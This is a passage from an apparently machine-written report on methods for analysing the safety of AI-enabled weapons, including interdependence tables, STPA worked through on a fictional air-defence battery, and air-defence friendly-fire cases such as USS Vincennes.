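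The result is encouraging, but the team included the method's inventors, and no comparable team used the same software without the tables. The team might have won because it had better walking software or a better operator. Its success also depended on being able to try again after the robot fell, which happened 12 times. A weapon's crew cannot undo an explosion, so any check has to happen before the weapon detonates.

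### Applying the table to weapon safety

If a human can monitor or override a learned function, its rating may drop enough that the Navy's reviewers don't have to do the code check required at index 1, which is impractical. In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, Nagy and Miller (2021) used the table to look for places where a human could monitor or override a function. In their slides, *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, Miller and Nagy hypothesized that the analysis would identify potential critical functions that use AI and suggest ways to deal with them.

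Under one definition, a function is critical partly because it runs without a human, so it can stop being critical when a human takes part. In the safety engineer's sense, the function is still critical, and only the required checking changes.

Their example is the Navy's fictional pair of delivery robots. The table has fifteen numbered capacities, from reading a database of obstacles to handing over the package. For each one, it names the component that does the work, the human who supports it, and the means of observing, predicting and directing it. The human works mainly through a screen with seven functions:

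| | What the user can do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take manual control of direction, speed and avoidance | Direct |
| 2 | Follow the system's actions and change who receives the package | Observe and direct |
| 3 | Cancel a delivery | Direct |
| 4 | Check the recipient by eye | Observe |
| 5 | Abort the operation | Direct |
| 6 | Change the likelihood of success that the system requires when it selects a recipient and a way to deliver | Direct |
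| 7 | Switch recognition or navigation from machine learning to a traditional method | Direct |

For prediction, the screen also shows the planned route in a window. This helps the user see where a robot will go, but not whom its recognition software will accept when it gets there. A weapon crew would have a similar problem, since a drone's path is much easier to predict than its next labeling error.

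#### The naive Bayes step

Row 4 concerns naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that treats pieces of evidence as independent. The mission planner uses it to choose the best attributes for describing each leg of a route. Nagy and Miller ask whether it could give a bad recommendation, whether people could misuse it, and whether an enemy could interfere with it. The user can inspect its statistics, correct the data and run it again, and may notice signs of tampering. The user could also enter wrong data, a risk Nagy and Miller would address through training. They conclude that an evaluator could rate this step's criticality as relatively low.

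In row 4 of the table, the supporting human is the evaluator, who reviews the system for safety. An evaluator who checks the statistics before certification cannot stop a bad route during a mission, so the lower rating makes sense only if the user performs the same check in service and has time to do it.

#### The random forest step

Row 5 concerns a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the data. The planner uses it to estimate probabilities and fill in missing attributes. Nagy and Miller call it a black box to evaluators, but say techniques exist to prove that its results are useful. Evaluators, they add, need to understand the proof. They suggest that the screen show where data are missing and how the algorithm filled the gap.

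This step therefore becomes less critical only if the user can judge the estimate. Otherwise, in Nagy and Miller's words, "final approval authority is meaningless", so an approval button alone should not lower a rating. However, they write about the user's "confidence" as well as the user's knowledge, and a user can have one without the other. A persuasive explanation might give a user great confidence in a bad estimate, and excessive trust is one of the failures they list.

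#### Recognising the recipient

In row 13, computer vision identifies the person who should receive the package. The user checks the identity through the robot's view, which reduces the function's autonomy and so its criticality. According to the same row, such a check may not be feasible in other systems, and the risk may have to be accepted. The Sandpiper without a radio link is one of those systems, so its image model would keep index 1.

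#### Gaps in the finished table

Rows 13 and 15, recognition and handover, do not list the cancel or abort functions. The user can check the recipient by eye and take manual control, but if a robot has found the wrong person, the obvious response is to cancel. The screen has a cancel function, so the omission may be an error in the table rather than a flaw in the design. An evaluator should still ask whether the function works at that stage.

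A more serious gap is that the human's support depends heavily on one screen, yet the table has no row for the connection to it. An enemy who jammed that connection could remove the checks on route, recipient and timing together. The method is supposed to reveal single points of failure, but it can reveal this one only if the analyst gives the connection its own row.

### 31 root causes, and the count of 465

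Nagy and Miller combine the table with a list of ways in which AI systems fail, in three categories. The system may produce biased, skewed or uncertain results. Its operators may distrust it, trust it too much, ignore it, misunderstand it or introduce errors. An enemy may take control of it, corrupt its results, jam it or steal information from it. Behind these failures are 31 root causes, which fall into eight groups:

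| Group | Causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7 | Someone labelled the data wrongly |
| Checking of data | 4 | The developer had poor criteria for accepting data |
| Algorithm | 4 | The model fits its training data well but fails on new data |
| Data in use | 3 | The system receives a type of data it cannot handle |
| Complexity in use | 2 | Events move too fast for human and machine to decide |
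| Operator trust | 4 | The operator relies too much on the system |
| Operator error | 3 | The operator misuses the system by accident |
| Attack | 4 | An enemy inserts false data |

In one example, a weapon uses radar images to recognise a turning point on its route. Someone has labelled the point as 1,500 feet high instead of 1,500 metres, so the weapon flies into the ground. In another, a ship's crew downloads new training data over a poor connection and mistakes a damaged file for a good one, so nobody knows how likely the weapon is to malfunction. Nagy and Miller therefore advise against updating training data on deployed ships and aircraft until the Navy understands the process better.

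They multiply the 31 causes by "at least 15 functions" to get at least 465 combinations for reviewers to assess. But their list of weapon functions, which runs from transport and storage to detonation, has only 13 entries, which would give 403 combinations.

The exact total matters little because it depends on how finely the analyst divides the functions and causes, which doesn't affect how safe the weapon is. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the same school, divides the steps from finding a target to attacking it into 28 functions. With 31 causes, that would give 868 combinations. The list of causes comes from Bonnie Johnson, who is also at the school and is not the Johnson of coactive design. A later version, in Johnson's *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (2022), has about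 20 causes, which would give about 260 combinations with the original 13 functions.

A count like this helps reviewers plan their work and check that nobody has skipped a combination, but it doesn't measure how likely or how harmful each one is. Many combinations may not apply. Storing a weapon in a bunker, for example, may involve no machine learning. If the Sandpiper used learned functions only to detect and identify objects, its list would have 62 entries. Some causes also overlap, such as "incomplete" and "unrepresentative" training data.

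The count also leaves out combinations of causes. Within a single function, the 31 causes can form 31 × 30 / 2 pairs, which by coincidence is also 465. The absence of a rare kind of tractor from the training data may be harmless if the crew looks carefully, but deadly if the crew also trusts the model too much.

### What Nagy and Miller concluded

Nagy and Miller say interdependence analysis does not completely solve the problem of evaluating machine learning in weapons. But they say it adds detail about which functions need evaluation, where a human might help, and what sort of screen the human would need. They acknowledge that the colours are subjective, but think choosing them makes the analyst consider the interaction carefully.

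Their trial was also an easy one because the screen's designer already knew about interdependence analysis. Their paper warns reviewers not to expect such a capable screen from every supplier. They did not compare the method with an ordinary hazard analysis, so nobody can tell how many problems it found that reviewers would otherwise have missed.

They propose a seventh column for the suspected root causes in each row and the reasons for suspecting them. The Navy might also require an interdependence analysis before it certifies a weapon, and follow up with the people who use the weapon in its first years of service. Analysis before certification would help because some designers build no way for the user to observe, predict or direct an algorithm, and a table would show this while there was still time to change the design. However, a supplier who wants a lower rating may fill in the cells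 generously, and a reviewer may find it hard to object because the colours are subjective.

### Later uses, and whether analysts agree

Roboticists still use the method. The thesis *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) draws on coactive design for the screens that expert operators use to write and supervise a robot's behaviour. But the survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), which includes Nagy and Miller's work, criticises studies of this kind for relying on fixed boundaries between tasks. A crew that can check a target in daylight may be unable to do so at night or after twenty hours awake. An analyst could partly address this by filling in a separate table for each set of conditions.

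*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) gives green 3 points, yellow 2, orange 1 and red 0, and adds up the points for each member of a team. This is risky for safety work because a drone with two greens and a red scores 6, the same as a drone with three yellows, even though the first cannot do one of its tasks at all.

The benefit to a team of meeting the three requirements is also uncertain. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether meeting them makes a machine a teammate, and cites research in which humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A supporter's yellow cell therefore marks a possibility that someone has to test with real operators.

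No published study appears to have asked independent teams to analyse the same weapon and then compared their tables. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) provide the closest evidence in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*. They extended the table to cover whether each party is willing and allowed to do a task, and replaced the colours with ticks and crosses. After trying an early version on two pairs of researchers, they gave the new one to a group of two firefighters and three researchers. The group had twenty minutes to plan how a firefighter and a robot would search a burning building.

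The participants had trouble with the basic terms. For example, they disagreed about whether a person who steers a robot by remote control is performing the task, supporting the robot or sharing the work. They eventually agreed on a completed table and said it would help with planning. But they filled it in together and could persuade one another to change their answers, so people working separately might have produced different tables.

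Centeio Jorge and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, which a hurried reader could mistake for agreement about the table. Kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this study, the two raters sorted the participants' remarks into themes. The same formula could be used in a proper test of the method. Suppose two analysts separately colour the Sandpiper's table and agree on 70% of the cells, when chance alone would produce 40% agreement. Their kappa would be (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.5. For a weapon, knowing how often they disagreed about the red cells would be even more useful.

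A newer method relies more on specific questions than on colours. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) draw the decisions of the human and the machine side by side and mark each point where information passes between them. At each point, the analyst asks how the machine's output could fail. For example, it might be inaccurate, change sharply after a small change in the input, or get worse in unfamiliar conditions. The analyst also asks whether the person will use the output as its designer intended.

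Larwood and colleagues give a fictional example in which an AI system recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. If a recommendation is too hard to understand in time, the controller may start to ignore the system or may accept its advice without understanding it. The same fault can lead to opposite human errors, which a single yellow cell would not show. Larwood and colleagues tell analysts to trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects, but they offer no fixed procedure.

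## Tracing how an interaction between human and machine becomes dangerous

An interdependence table records what a crew and a machine need from each other, but not how a particular order, given at a particular moment, leads to a death. Analysts can work that out with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They list the commands that people and machines can give, find the circumstances in which each command would be dangerous, and then look for reasons why a person or machine might give it anyway.

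### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In a handbook for users of the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe Navy aircraft that were carrying missiles from one place to another. One pilot was told to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile as a test. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile. The pilot had followed orders, and the software had worked as its designers intended.

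Older methods look for parts that fail. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), for example, the analyst takes each part in turn and asks how it could fail and what would follow. Engineers can then combine the results. If a system needs all its parts, and they fail independently with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that it works is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A system with ten parts that each fail once in a thousand flights works on about 99% of flights. In the Navy test, the live missile would still have left the aircraft even if every part's failure probability p had been zero and the formula had given a reliability of 100%.

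A presentation from INCOSE, the systems engineers' professional body, assigns FMEA to scenarios that are unreliable but safe, and STPA to those that are unsafe but reliable. FMEA can also find dangerous failures, such as a fuze that unlocks on the launch rail, but the division does explain why a weapon can pass a careful search for broken parts and still be dangerous. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, a 2026 paper on a medical robot, lists the usual sources of such accidents as software logic, mismatched timing, wrong assumptions between parts of a system, and poor coordination between people and automation.

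### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The Lapwing is an invented air-defence battery that protects an airbase. Its radar follows everything in the air nearby, and a learned function labels each radar track as friendly, civilian or hostile. Friendly aircraft also carry transponders, which answer a radio challenge with a code. One operator sits at a screen and has three commands:

- "Engage" launches an interceptor at the track that the screen highlights.
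- "Hold fire" blocks all launches until the operator lifts it, and makes any interceptor already in flight destroy itself.
- "Switch to automatic mode" lets the software attack every track it labels hostile. In manual mode, the software waits for the operator.

An STPA begins with the losses that the people responsible for the system want to prevent. For the Lapwing, one loss is that the battery kills friendly forces or civilians (L1). Another is that an incoming missile gets through and kills people on the base (L2).

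The analyst then names the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings:

- **H1:** The battery attacks an aircraft that is not hostile (leads to L1).
- **H2:** The battery does not attack an incoming missile that it could intercept (leads to L2).

Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. "Radar failure" does not belong on the list because it is a cause inside one component. They also exclude any state that the system has to be in to do its job, such as "a friendly aircraft is within range". McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, lists that state as a hazard for a missile battery, but acknowledges that nobody can remove it and still carry out the mission.

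The system's safety constraints come from restating its hazards as requirements. The Lapwing must not attack non-hostile aircraft, and it must attack incoming missiles in time. McCarthy adds another constraint, that there must be a way to stop the engagement if the battery does launch at a friendly aircraft.

The next step is a diagram of who controls what, known as the control structure. Commands run down it and feedback runs up. The Lapwing's has three controllers:

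| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion headquarters | Airspace plan, permission to use automatic mode | Radio reports from the operator |
| Operator | "Engage", "hold fire", "switch to automatic mode" | Tracks, labels and mode on the screen |
| Fire-control software | Launch and self-destruct orders | Radar echoes, transponder replies, launcher status |

Each controller also has a process model, the picture of the situation it bases its commands on. The operator's model is a set of beliefs, and the software's is stored data, such as the label on each track. Many accidents begin when a controller's process model stops matching reality.

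Just drawing the diagram can reveal problems. Here, headquarters learns what the battery is doing only if the operator has time to radio in, which is least likely during an attack.

### Ten unsafe control actions

A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it when it should, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Leveson and Thomas say this list is provably complete. Three commands and four types make twelve combinations, but duration matters only for "hold fire", because the other two commands are momentary. The table gives one example of each of the remaining ten.

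| | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint on the operator or design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Engage" not given | In manual mode, the operator does not order "engage" while an incoming missile is within reach | H2 | The operator must order "engage" before the missile is too close to intercept |
| 2 | "Engage" given | The operator orders "engage" when the highlighted track is a friendly aircraft | H1 | The operator must not order "engage" against a friendly aircraft |
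| 3 | "Engage" too late | The operator orders "engage" just after the highlight has jumped from a missile to a friendly aircraft | H1 | The order must apply only to the track that the operator checked |
| 4 | "Hold fire" not given | The operator does not order "hold fire" while an interceptor is flying towards a friendly aircraft | H1 | The operator must stop any interceptor that is flying towards a friendly aircraft |
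| 5 | "Hold fire" given | The operator orders "hold fire" while an interceptor is closing on an incoming missile | H2 | The operator must not stop an interceptor that is closing on an incoming missile |
| 6 | "Hold fire" too late | The operator orders "hold fire" when the interceptor is so close that its debris hits the friendly aircraft | H1 | The order must come early enough for the debris to miss |
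| 7 | "Hold fire" lifted too soon | In automatic mode, the operator lifts the hold while a friendly aircraft with a hostile label is in range | H1 | The operator must not lift the hold in automatic mode while such an aircraft is in range |
| 8 | Automatic mode not ordered | The operator stays in manual mode while missiles arrive faster than one person can approve launches | H2 | The operator must switch before the attack outpaces manual approval |
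| 9 | Automatic mode ordered | The operator switches to automatic while a friendly aircraft with a hostile label is in range | H1 | The operator must not switch while such an aircraft is in range |
| 10 | Automatic mode too early | The operator switches before loading the day's airspace plan, with friendly flights due | H1 | The operator must load the plan before switching |

Each entry describes the true situation, not what the operator believes about it. The analyst keeps an entry even if the design already has a safeguard against it, because the safeguard may fail in use.

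The four types resemble the questions in a functional hazard analysis, which also cover functions that fail to happen or happen at the wrong time. But STPA applies the types to the operator's orders as well as the machine's functions, and requires a context for each. In automatic mode the software orders launches itself, so a full analysis needs a similar table for the software.

Most of the constraints look obvious, such as not shooting at friendly aircraft. The list is more useful when the analyst compares its entries, because they can conflict. Suppose one interceptor is flying towards a friendly jet and another towards an incoming missile. The operator must order "hold fire" to save the jet (row 4), but the order would also destroy the interceptor protecting the base, so the operator must not give it (row 5). Training cannot resolve this conflict, so the designers need to let the operator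 stop one interceptor at a time.

Automatic mode creates a similar conflict. If a missile arrives every six seconds and the operator needs ten seconds to approve each launch, four missiles will be waiting after a minute. The operator therefore has to switch to automatic mode (row 8), even if a friendly aircraft mislabelled as hostile is in range (row 9). One remedy would be a button that lets the operator correct the label on a single track and prevents the software from changing it back.

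### Why an operator would lift the hold too soon

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons: the controller may break down, follow poor rules, receive a bad command from another controller, or have a wrong process model. The analyst also considers correct commands that go wrong on the way, as when jamming blocks a self-destruct order.

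In one example, an operator lifts "hold fire" too soon. The Lapwing is in automatic mode when a friendly transport plane approaches behind a ridge that blocks its transponder signal. The software labels the plane hostile, but the operator recognises it from the airspace plan and orders "hold fire". During a hold, the screen displays HOLD in place of the mode.

A second operator then takes over, who knows about the transport plane, wants to be ready for a real missile, and intends to approve every launch by hand. This operator lifts the hold. The software resumes its previous mode, finds a hostile track within range, and launches.

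Every component worked as designed. Even the wrong label can be within specification, because software required to label 99% of tracks correctly can still mislabel this one. The second operator made a sensible decision based on a wrong belief about the mode, and nothing on the screen gave them reason to doubt it.

The scenario leads to requirements that are much more specific than "do not lift the hold too soon". The screen must always show the mode, and lifting a hold must return the battery to manual. The second change could let a missile through, because after a hold during a heavy attack the operator needs time to switch back to automatic. The analyst therefore has to run the new design through the table again.

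STPA can include a learned function even if nobody understands its internal numbers, because the analyst only has to say which outputs would be dangerous and when. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies it to a neural network that controls a system while a runtime monitor supervises it. But STPA cannot show how often the Lapwing's model will mislabel a transport plane. Leveson herself does not think better analysis makes AI trustworthy, and in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) she argues for keeping it out of nuclear command systems altogether because nobody can provide enough assurance that it is safe.

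### The analysis of US missile defence

The best-documented use of STPA on a real weapon is an assessment of the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, which joins radars, ships, command software and interceptors that separate programs had developed. Each program had its own safety work, but connecting the parts created new risks. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) explains how analysts searched for ways the combined system might launch an interceptor by mistake, and illustrates the work with a fictional interceptor system.

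One worksheet concerns "fire enable", a command that allows a launch station to accept firing instructions. If the command is missing or late, no accidental launch follows, so the analysts set those cases aside. If it is wrong or early, it opens a period in which further errors could cause a launch. They found two ways this could happen:

- The fire-control computer sends "fire enable" when an operator enters "weapons free" and the system has at least one active track. Operators choose the rules by which old tracks become inactive. If they deselect every rule, old tracks stay active for ever, and an accidental "weapons free" would enable firing with no threat in the sky.
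- Crews regularly test the system with a simulated interceptor. When someone connects a live one instead, the launch station reports the change, but a short delay passes before the report arrives. During that delay, a command meant for the test could reach a live launcher.

Neither case involves a broken component. The worksheet also shows how much the results depend on which losses are chosen. Pereira and colleagues were looking for accidental launches, so they treated a missing "fire enable" as a concern for the mission. On the Lapwing's list, the same omission would lead to H2.

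Pereira and colleagues value the method partly because analysts know they are finished when they have examined every control action. This helps with planning, but the analysis is only as complete as the diagram. If the diagram omits the technician who can connect a live interceptor, the analysts will not examine what happens when the technician does so. The published account does not report how many findings the analysis produced for the real system or how many staff hours it took. It is therefore evidence that a large weapon program could use STPA, but not that STPA found more than another method would have.

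### Several operators and several machines

The basic method examines one controller's commands at a time, but some accidents only happen when there are two controllers. If the Lapwing had two operators, each might see an interceptor heading for a friendly jet and assume that the other had ordered "hold fire".

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) extends STPA to "unsafe combinations of control actions". Suppose two operators can each order "engage" and "hold fire". Each operator may or may not give each command, so there are 2⁴, or 16, combinations to check. The order of the commands adds eight cases, such as one operator starting a command before the other ends one. For n controllers with m commands each, there are 2ⁿᵐ combinations, or 512 for three controllers with three commands each. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore developed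 an algorithm to automate part of the search.

To explain how a dangerous combination might arise, the analyst considers nine features of teamwork:

| Feature | What the analyst examines |
|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | How controllers at the same level arrange their actions |
| Mutually closing control loops | How controllers depend on one another to complete a loop of command and feedback |
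| Cognitive alignment | Whether their process models agree |
| Shared authority | Whether several can command the same process |
| Transfer of authority | How control passes from one to another |
| Dynamic authority | How authority changes during operation |
| Dynamic hierarchy | How the chain of command changes |
| Dynamic membership | Who joins or leaves the team |
| Dynamic connectivity | Which links appear or disappear |

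In one example, an automated controller proposes plans for a group of drones and a person approves them. If the controller revises its plan too often, the person has to keep restarting the review, and may approve a plan after it has stopped making sense. The Lapwing would have the same problem if its software re-ranked targets every second.

Kopeikin and colleagues also sorted 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. On average, systems still in planning had more of the nine features than systems in service. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that designers are moving towards arrangements that the basic method handles least well.

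STPA-Coordination is a separate extension with nine elements, including authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding. The analyst checks the control structure against each element and asks how a gap could make a command unsafe. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues used it at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment on a five-day course for operators of reconnaissance drones (*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, 2026). Trainees managed up to three drones and swapped between two jobs. The mission operator assigned tasks and watched the scene, and the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries.

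When trainees swapped jobs, they sometimes misread whether a message was an order or a suggestion from an equal, which delayed tasks. Spoken alerts such as "new detection" could overwhelm them. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a radio link failed, but operators were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise and whether it would continue its task. Stensrud and colleagues recommended clearer signs of who is in command, better filtering of alerts, and more practice with changing scenarios.

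These findings apply to armed systems too, because a Lapwing crew could confuse an order with a suggestion just as easily. But the evidence is thin. The detailed analysis draws on pre-examination sessions held on one day, 1 February 2024, and one of them stopped early because of wind. Stensrud and colleagues say the method was more complete than ad hoc analysis could be, but they did not test this by giving the same sessions to analysts using another method.

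### Pairing the operator's decisions with the machine's

STPA works well for analysing commands that go down the hierarchy. The method of Larwood and colleagues, published in December 2025, focuses more on information that an AI system sends up to a person. Their diagram shows the human and the machine side by side, each with a loop that runs from observing to orienting, deciding and acting. At every hand-over between the loops, the analyst applies a general list of failures and adapts it to the system.

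For the Lapwing, the most important hand-over is the moment when the software's label reaches the operator. Larwood and colleagues' questions about machine behaviour would produce a list like this:

| Question | A possible failure in the Lapwing |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: how likely is an acceptable answer? | Labels are good overall but poor for transport planes |
| Bias: do the errors have a pattern? | Most wrong labels concern slow aircraft near hills |
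| Variability: does the same input always give the same answer? | A replay of the same track produces a different label |
| Stability: can a small change in the input alter the answer a lot? | The label flips as a plane turns |
| Uncertainty: does the system report its confidence? | The screen shows "hostile" for a score of 51% |
| Robustness: does performance decline gradually in unfamiliar conditions? | A new type of drone gets a confident but meaningless label |

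The questions about human intent would reveal other problems. An operator might misuse the system by approving every hostile label without looking at the track, or start ignoring labels after a week of false alarms, which Larwood and colleagues call disuse.

When a track's label keeps switching between hostile and not hostile, an analyst can trace the problem upwards to its causes and downwards to its effects. Upwards, the analyst may find that the software calls a track hostile whenever its score exceeds 50%, and that the scores of turning aircraft vary between 45% and 55%. Downwards, the analyst may find that an operator who sees the label switching could wait too long to stop a missile, or could press "engage" while a friendly plane is labelled hostile.

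Larwood and colleagues recommend looking for parts of a design that dampen such failures. The Lapwing could change a label to hostile only when the score rises above 60% and change it back only when the score falls below 40%, which would stop the flicker. But the analyst also has to trace the new problem this creates. If the software first labels a friendly plane hostile with a score of 65%, and the score then falls to 45%, the wrong label will stay on the screen.

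The marking of hand-overs, the questions and the tracing all carry over from air traffic control to weapons, but rejecting the machine's advice has different consequences. An air traffic controller who cannot understand a recommendation can use another plan and loses only the benefit of the AI. A Lapwing operator who distrusts a label may have no other way to identify the track and less than a minute to decide. Airline pilots also want controllers to know who they are, while an enemy will try to make a missile look like an airliner. Larwood and colleagues plan to add questions about security, which a weapon analysis would need from the start. They have not yet tested whether their method finds more problems than other methods do.

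### Breaking links in a network

Researchers have also tried a "broken links" method on naval training. The analyst draws a network of people, tasks and information, then removes one link at a time and checks which parts of the work suffer. If the Lapwing lost its link to headquarters, for example, the operator would work from an old airspace plan and might not recognise a flight that had changed its route.

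This is a sensible way to prepare for jamming or a broken radio. It would be less likely to reveal the problem with the change of operators, because in that case the screen showed everything its designers intended. Stanton, Harvey and Allison (2019) applied the Systems Theoretic Accident Model and Process (STAMP), the accident model behind STPA, to Royal Navy training in which Hawk jets imitate missiles that skim the sea. The pilots fly about 50 feet above the water without a radar altimeter, and some jets have hit the surface. The training puts the aircrew at risk to prepare the ships, and an analysis that covered only the ships would miss that risk.

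### Yields and costs

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, including fault trees and a version of FMEA, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. For details, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops. The claim may be right, but it comes from the people who developed and teach the method.

In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, McCafferty and Bumgardner report that STPA took significantly longer than the usual hazard analysis for flight tests. Their team applied it at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320, built at about one-eighth scale. They needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they felt comfortable with the method. The team examined 33 control actions and found 73 ways in which they could be unsafe.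 McCafferty and Bumgardner thought STPA was likely to identify more risks than the usual analysis, but they did not count what the usual analysis would have found.

The two accounts can both be true, because the Dutch team were beginners and were comparing STPA with a fairly quick planning exercise, not with a full fault tree. McCafferty and Bumgardner expect later uses to go much faster. They also report that drawing the control structure exposed wrong assumptions about how the aircraft worked, a benefit that a count of hazards would miss. The engineers had to consult documents, and in one case the programmer, to settle whether a roll command also moved the flaps.

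STPA was weaker at finding specific hardware and software failures. For example, it could not show whether the team had chosen the right batteries. The team also removed from the analysis unsafe control actions that depended on several earlier mistakes, so that each remedy could address a specific controller or command. That may be reasonable for a model aircraft, but it would be dangerous for a weapon such as the Lapwing, which shoots down the transport plane only after a blocked signal, a wrong label and a change of operators.

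Montes (2016) argues that the method should also give analysts more guidance on how people contribute to accidents, and adds some in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, a thesis that Leveson supervised. Without that guidance, an analyst might write "the operator believes the battery is in manual mode" and never ask about fatigue or pressure from commanders.

Hazard analysis methods have been compared directly on civil products. The survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) cites a comparison of STPA with FMEA and two other methods on automatic emergency brakes. No published comparison appears to have had independent teams apply different methods to the same AI-enabled weapon and counted the hazards each method found.

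### Which method to use at each stage

| Stage | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First concept | STPA with a rough diagram | The design can still change, and one controller, one command and one controlled process are enough to begin |
| Dividing the work and designing screens | Interdependence analysis, then paired decision loops | The analyst can specify what the operator must see and check how the operator might misread it |
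| Adding operators, drones or other batteries | STPA-Coordination or unsafe combinations | The danger may lie in two commands that are safe separately |
| Detailed design | FMEA for hardware, functional hazard analysis for software ratings | STPA is weak on specific failures and gives no software criticality index |
| Planning communications | Broken links | The crew needs to know which tasks depend on each connection |
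| Planning tests | STPA on the finished design | Loss scenarios suggest what to test and rehearse |

A team with little time should begin with the commands that release the weapon, stop it or change its mode, and write full loss scenarios for those. It should start this work before testing. The Dutch team applied STPA when the aircraft's design was largely fixed, so most of its remedies were procedures and checklists. If the Lapwing's team started that late, it could only tell operators to check the mode before lifting a hold, and a tired operator might forget to do so during an attack.

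## Checking the list against accidents and wartime errors

An analysis of critical functions is useful only if it would have pointed to the functions that failed in real accidents. The best-documented accidents are in air defence, where official inquiries have examined several cases of crews shooting down friendly or civilian aircraft. The inquiries did not attribute these accidents to learned functions, so the cases mainly test how well an analysis deals with people, conventional software and the links between them.

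| Case | Function that failed, and who performed it | What the humans could see | Time to decide | Outcome and official finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Identification, by the crew | Correct height on individual consoles, but not on the large screens | Less than a minute | 290 people died on an airliner; the captain acted prudently |
| Patriot and British Tornado, 2003 | Identification, by software, with the crew's approval | A missile symbol, and no reply from the aircraft's transponder | About a minute | Two airmen died; a British board found eight contributory factors |
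| Patriot and US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Identification, by two batteries and a command centre; possibly mode selection | Matching reports of a missile | Unclear | The pilot died; all three units mistook the jet for a missile |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Identification, by a crew with faulty equipment | Friendly jets marked "unknown" | Unclear | One jet lost, its crew rescued; the decision to fire was wrong |

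### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting small Iranian boats when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traces how the crew came to mistake it for an F-14 fighter. An operator challenged the aircraft's transponder and received a military code, possibly from another aircraft on the ground. The equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airfield unless someone moved the setting by hand. A sailor then looked for the flight in the airline timetable and missed it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history, says this was partly because the room was dark, the route crossed a time zone and the flight was 27 minutes late.

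As the airliner came closer, an operator repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recordings show that it was climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser could have seen this on the console in front of him but passed on the report without looking. The captain was following the boats on a large screen that could not show live altitude.

There are two explanations for the false report. A medical team suggested that stress and expectation had led the operator to reject data that did not fit an attack. According to Cox, the ship's computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he got an answer that was correct for the jet, not the airliner. This explains the answer, but does not easily explain why the operator kept reporting a descent if,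 as the investigation found, his own console showed a climb.

An interdependence table with a row for "judge whether the aircraft is climbing" would probably have exposed the weakness. The Lieber Institute article reports that operators had to compare altitude readings and work out the change themselves during a battle. A systems engineer had suggested displaying the rate of change, but the designers did not adopt the idea.

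Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. General Crist of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal and censured the adviser. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, and the defence secretary withdrew the censure. Crowe wrote that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had performed as designed, but he also recommended examining a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen.

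The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft. The frigate's captain saw that it was climbing steadily and not emitting fighter radar signals, and decided that it was an airliner. Cox writes that the captain assumed the Vincennes had better information and so did not transmit his assessment. An analysis that covered only the Vincennes would have missed this chance to prevent the attack.

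### The British Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

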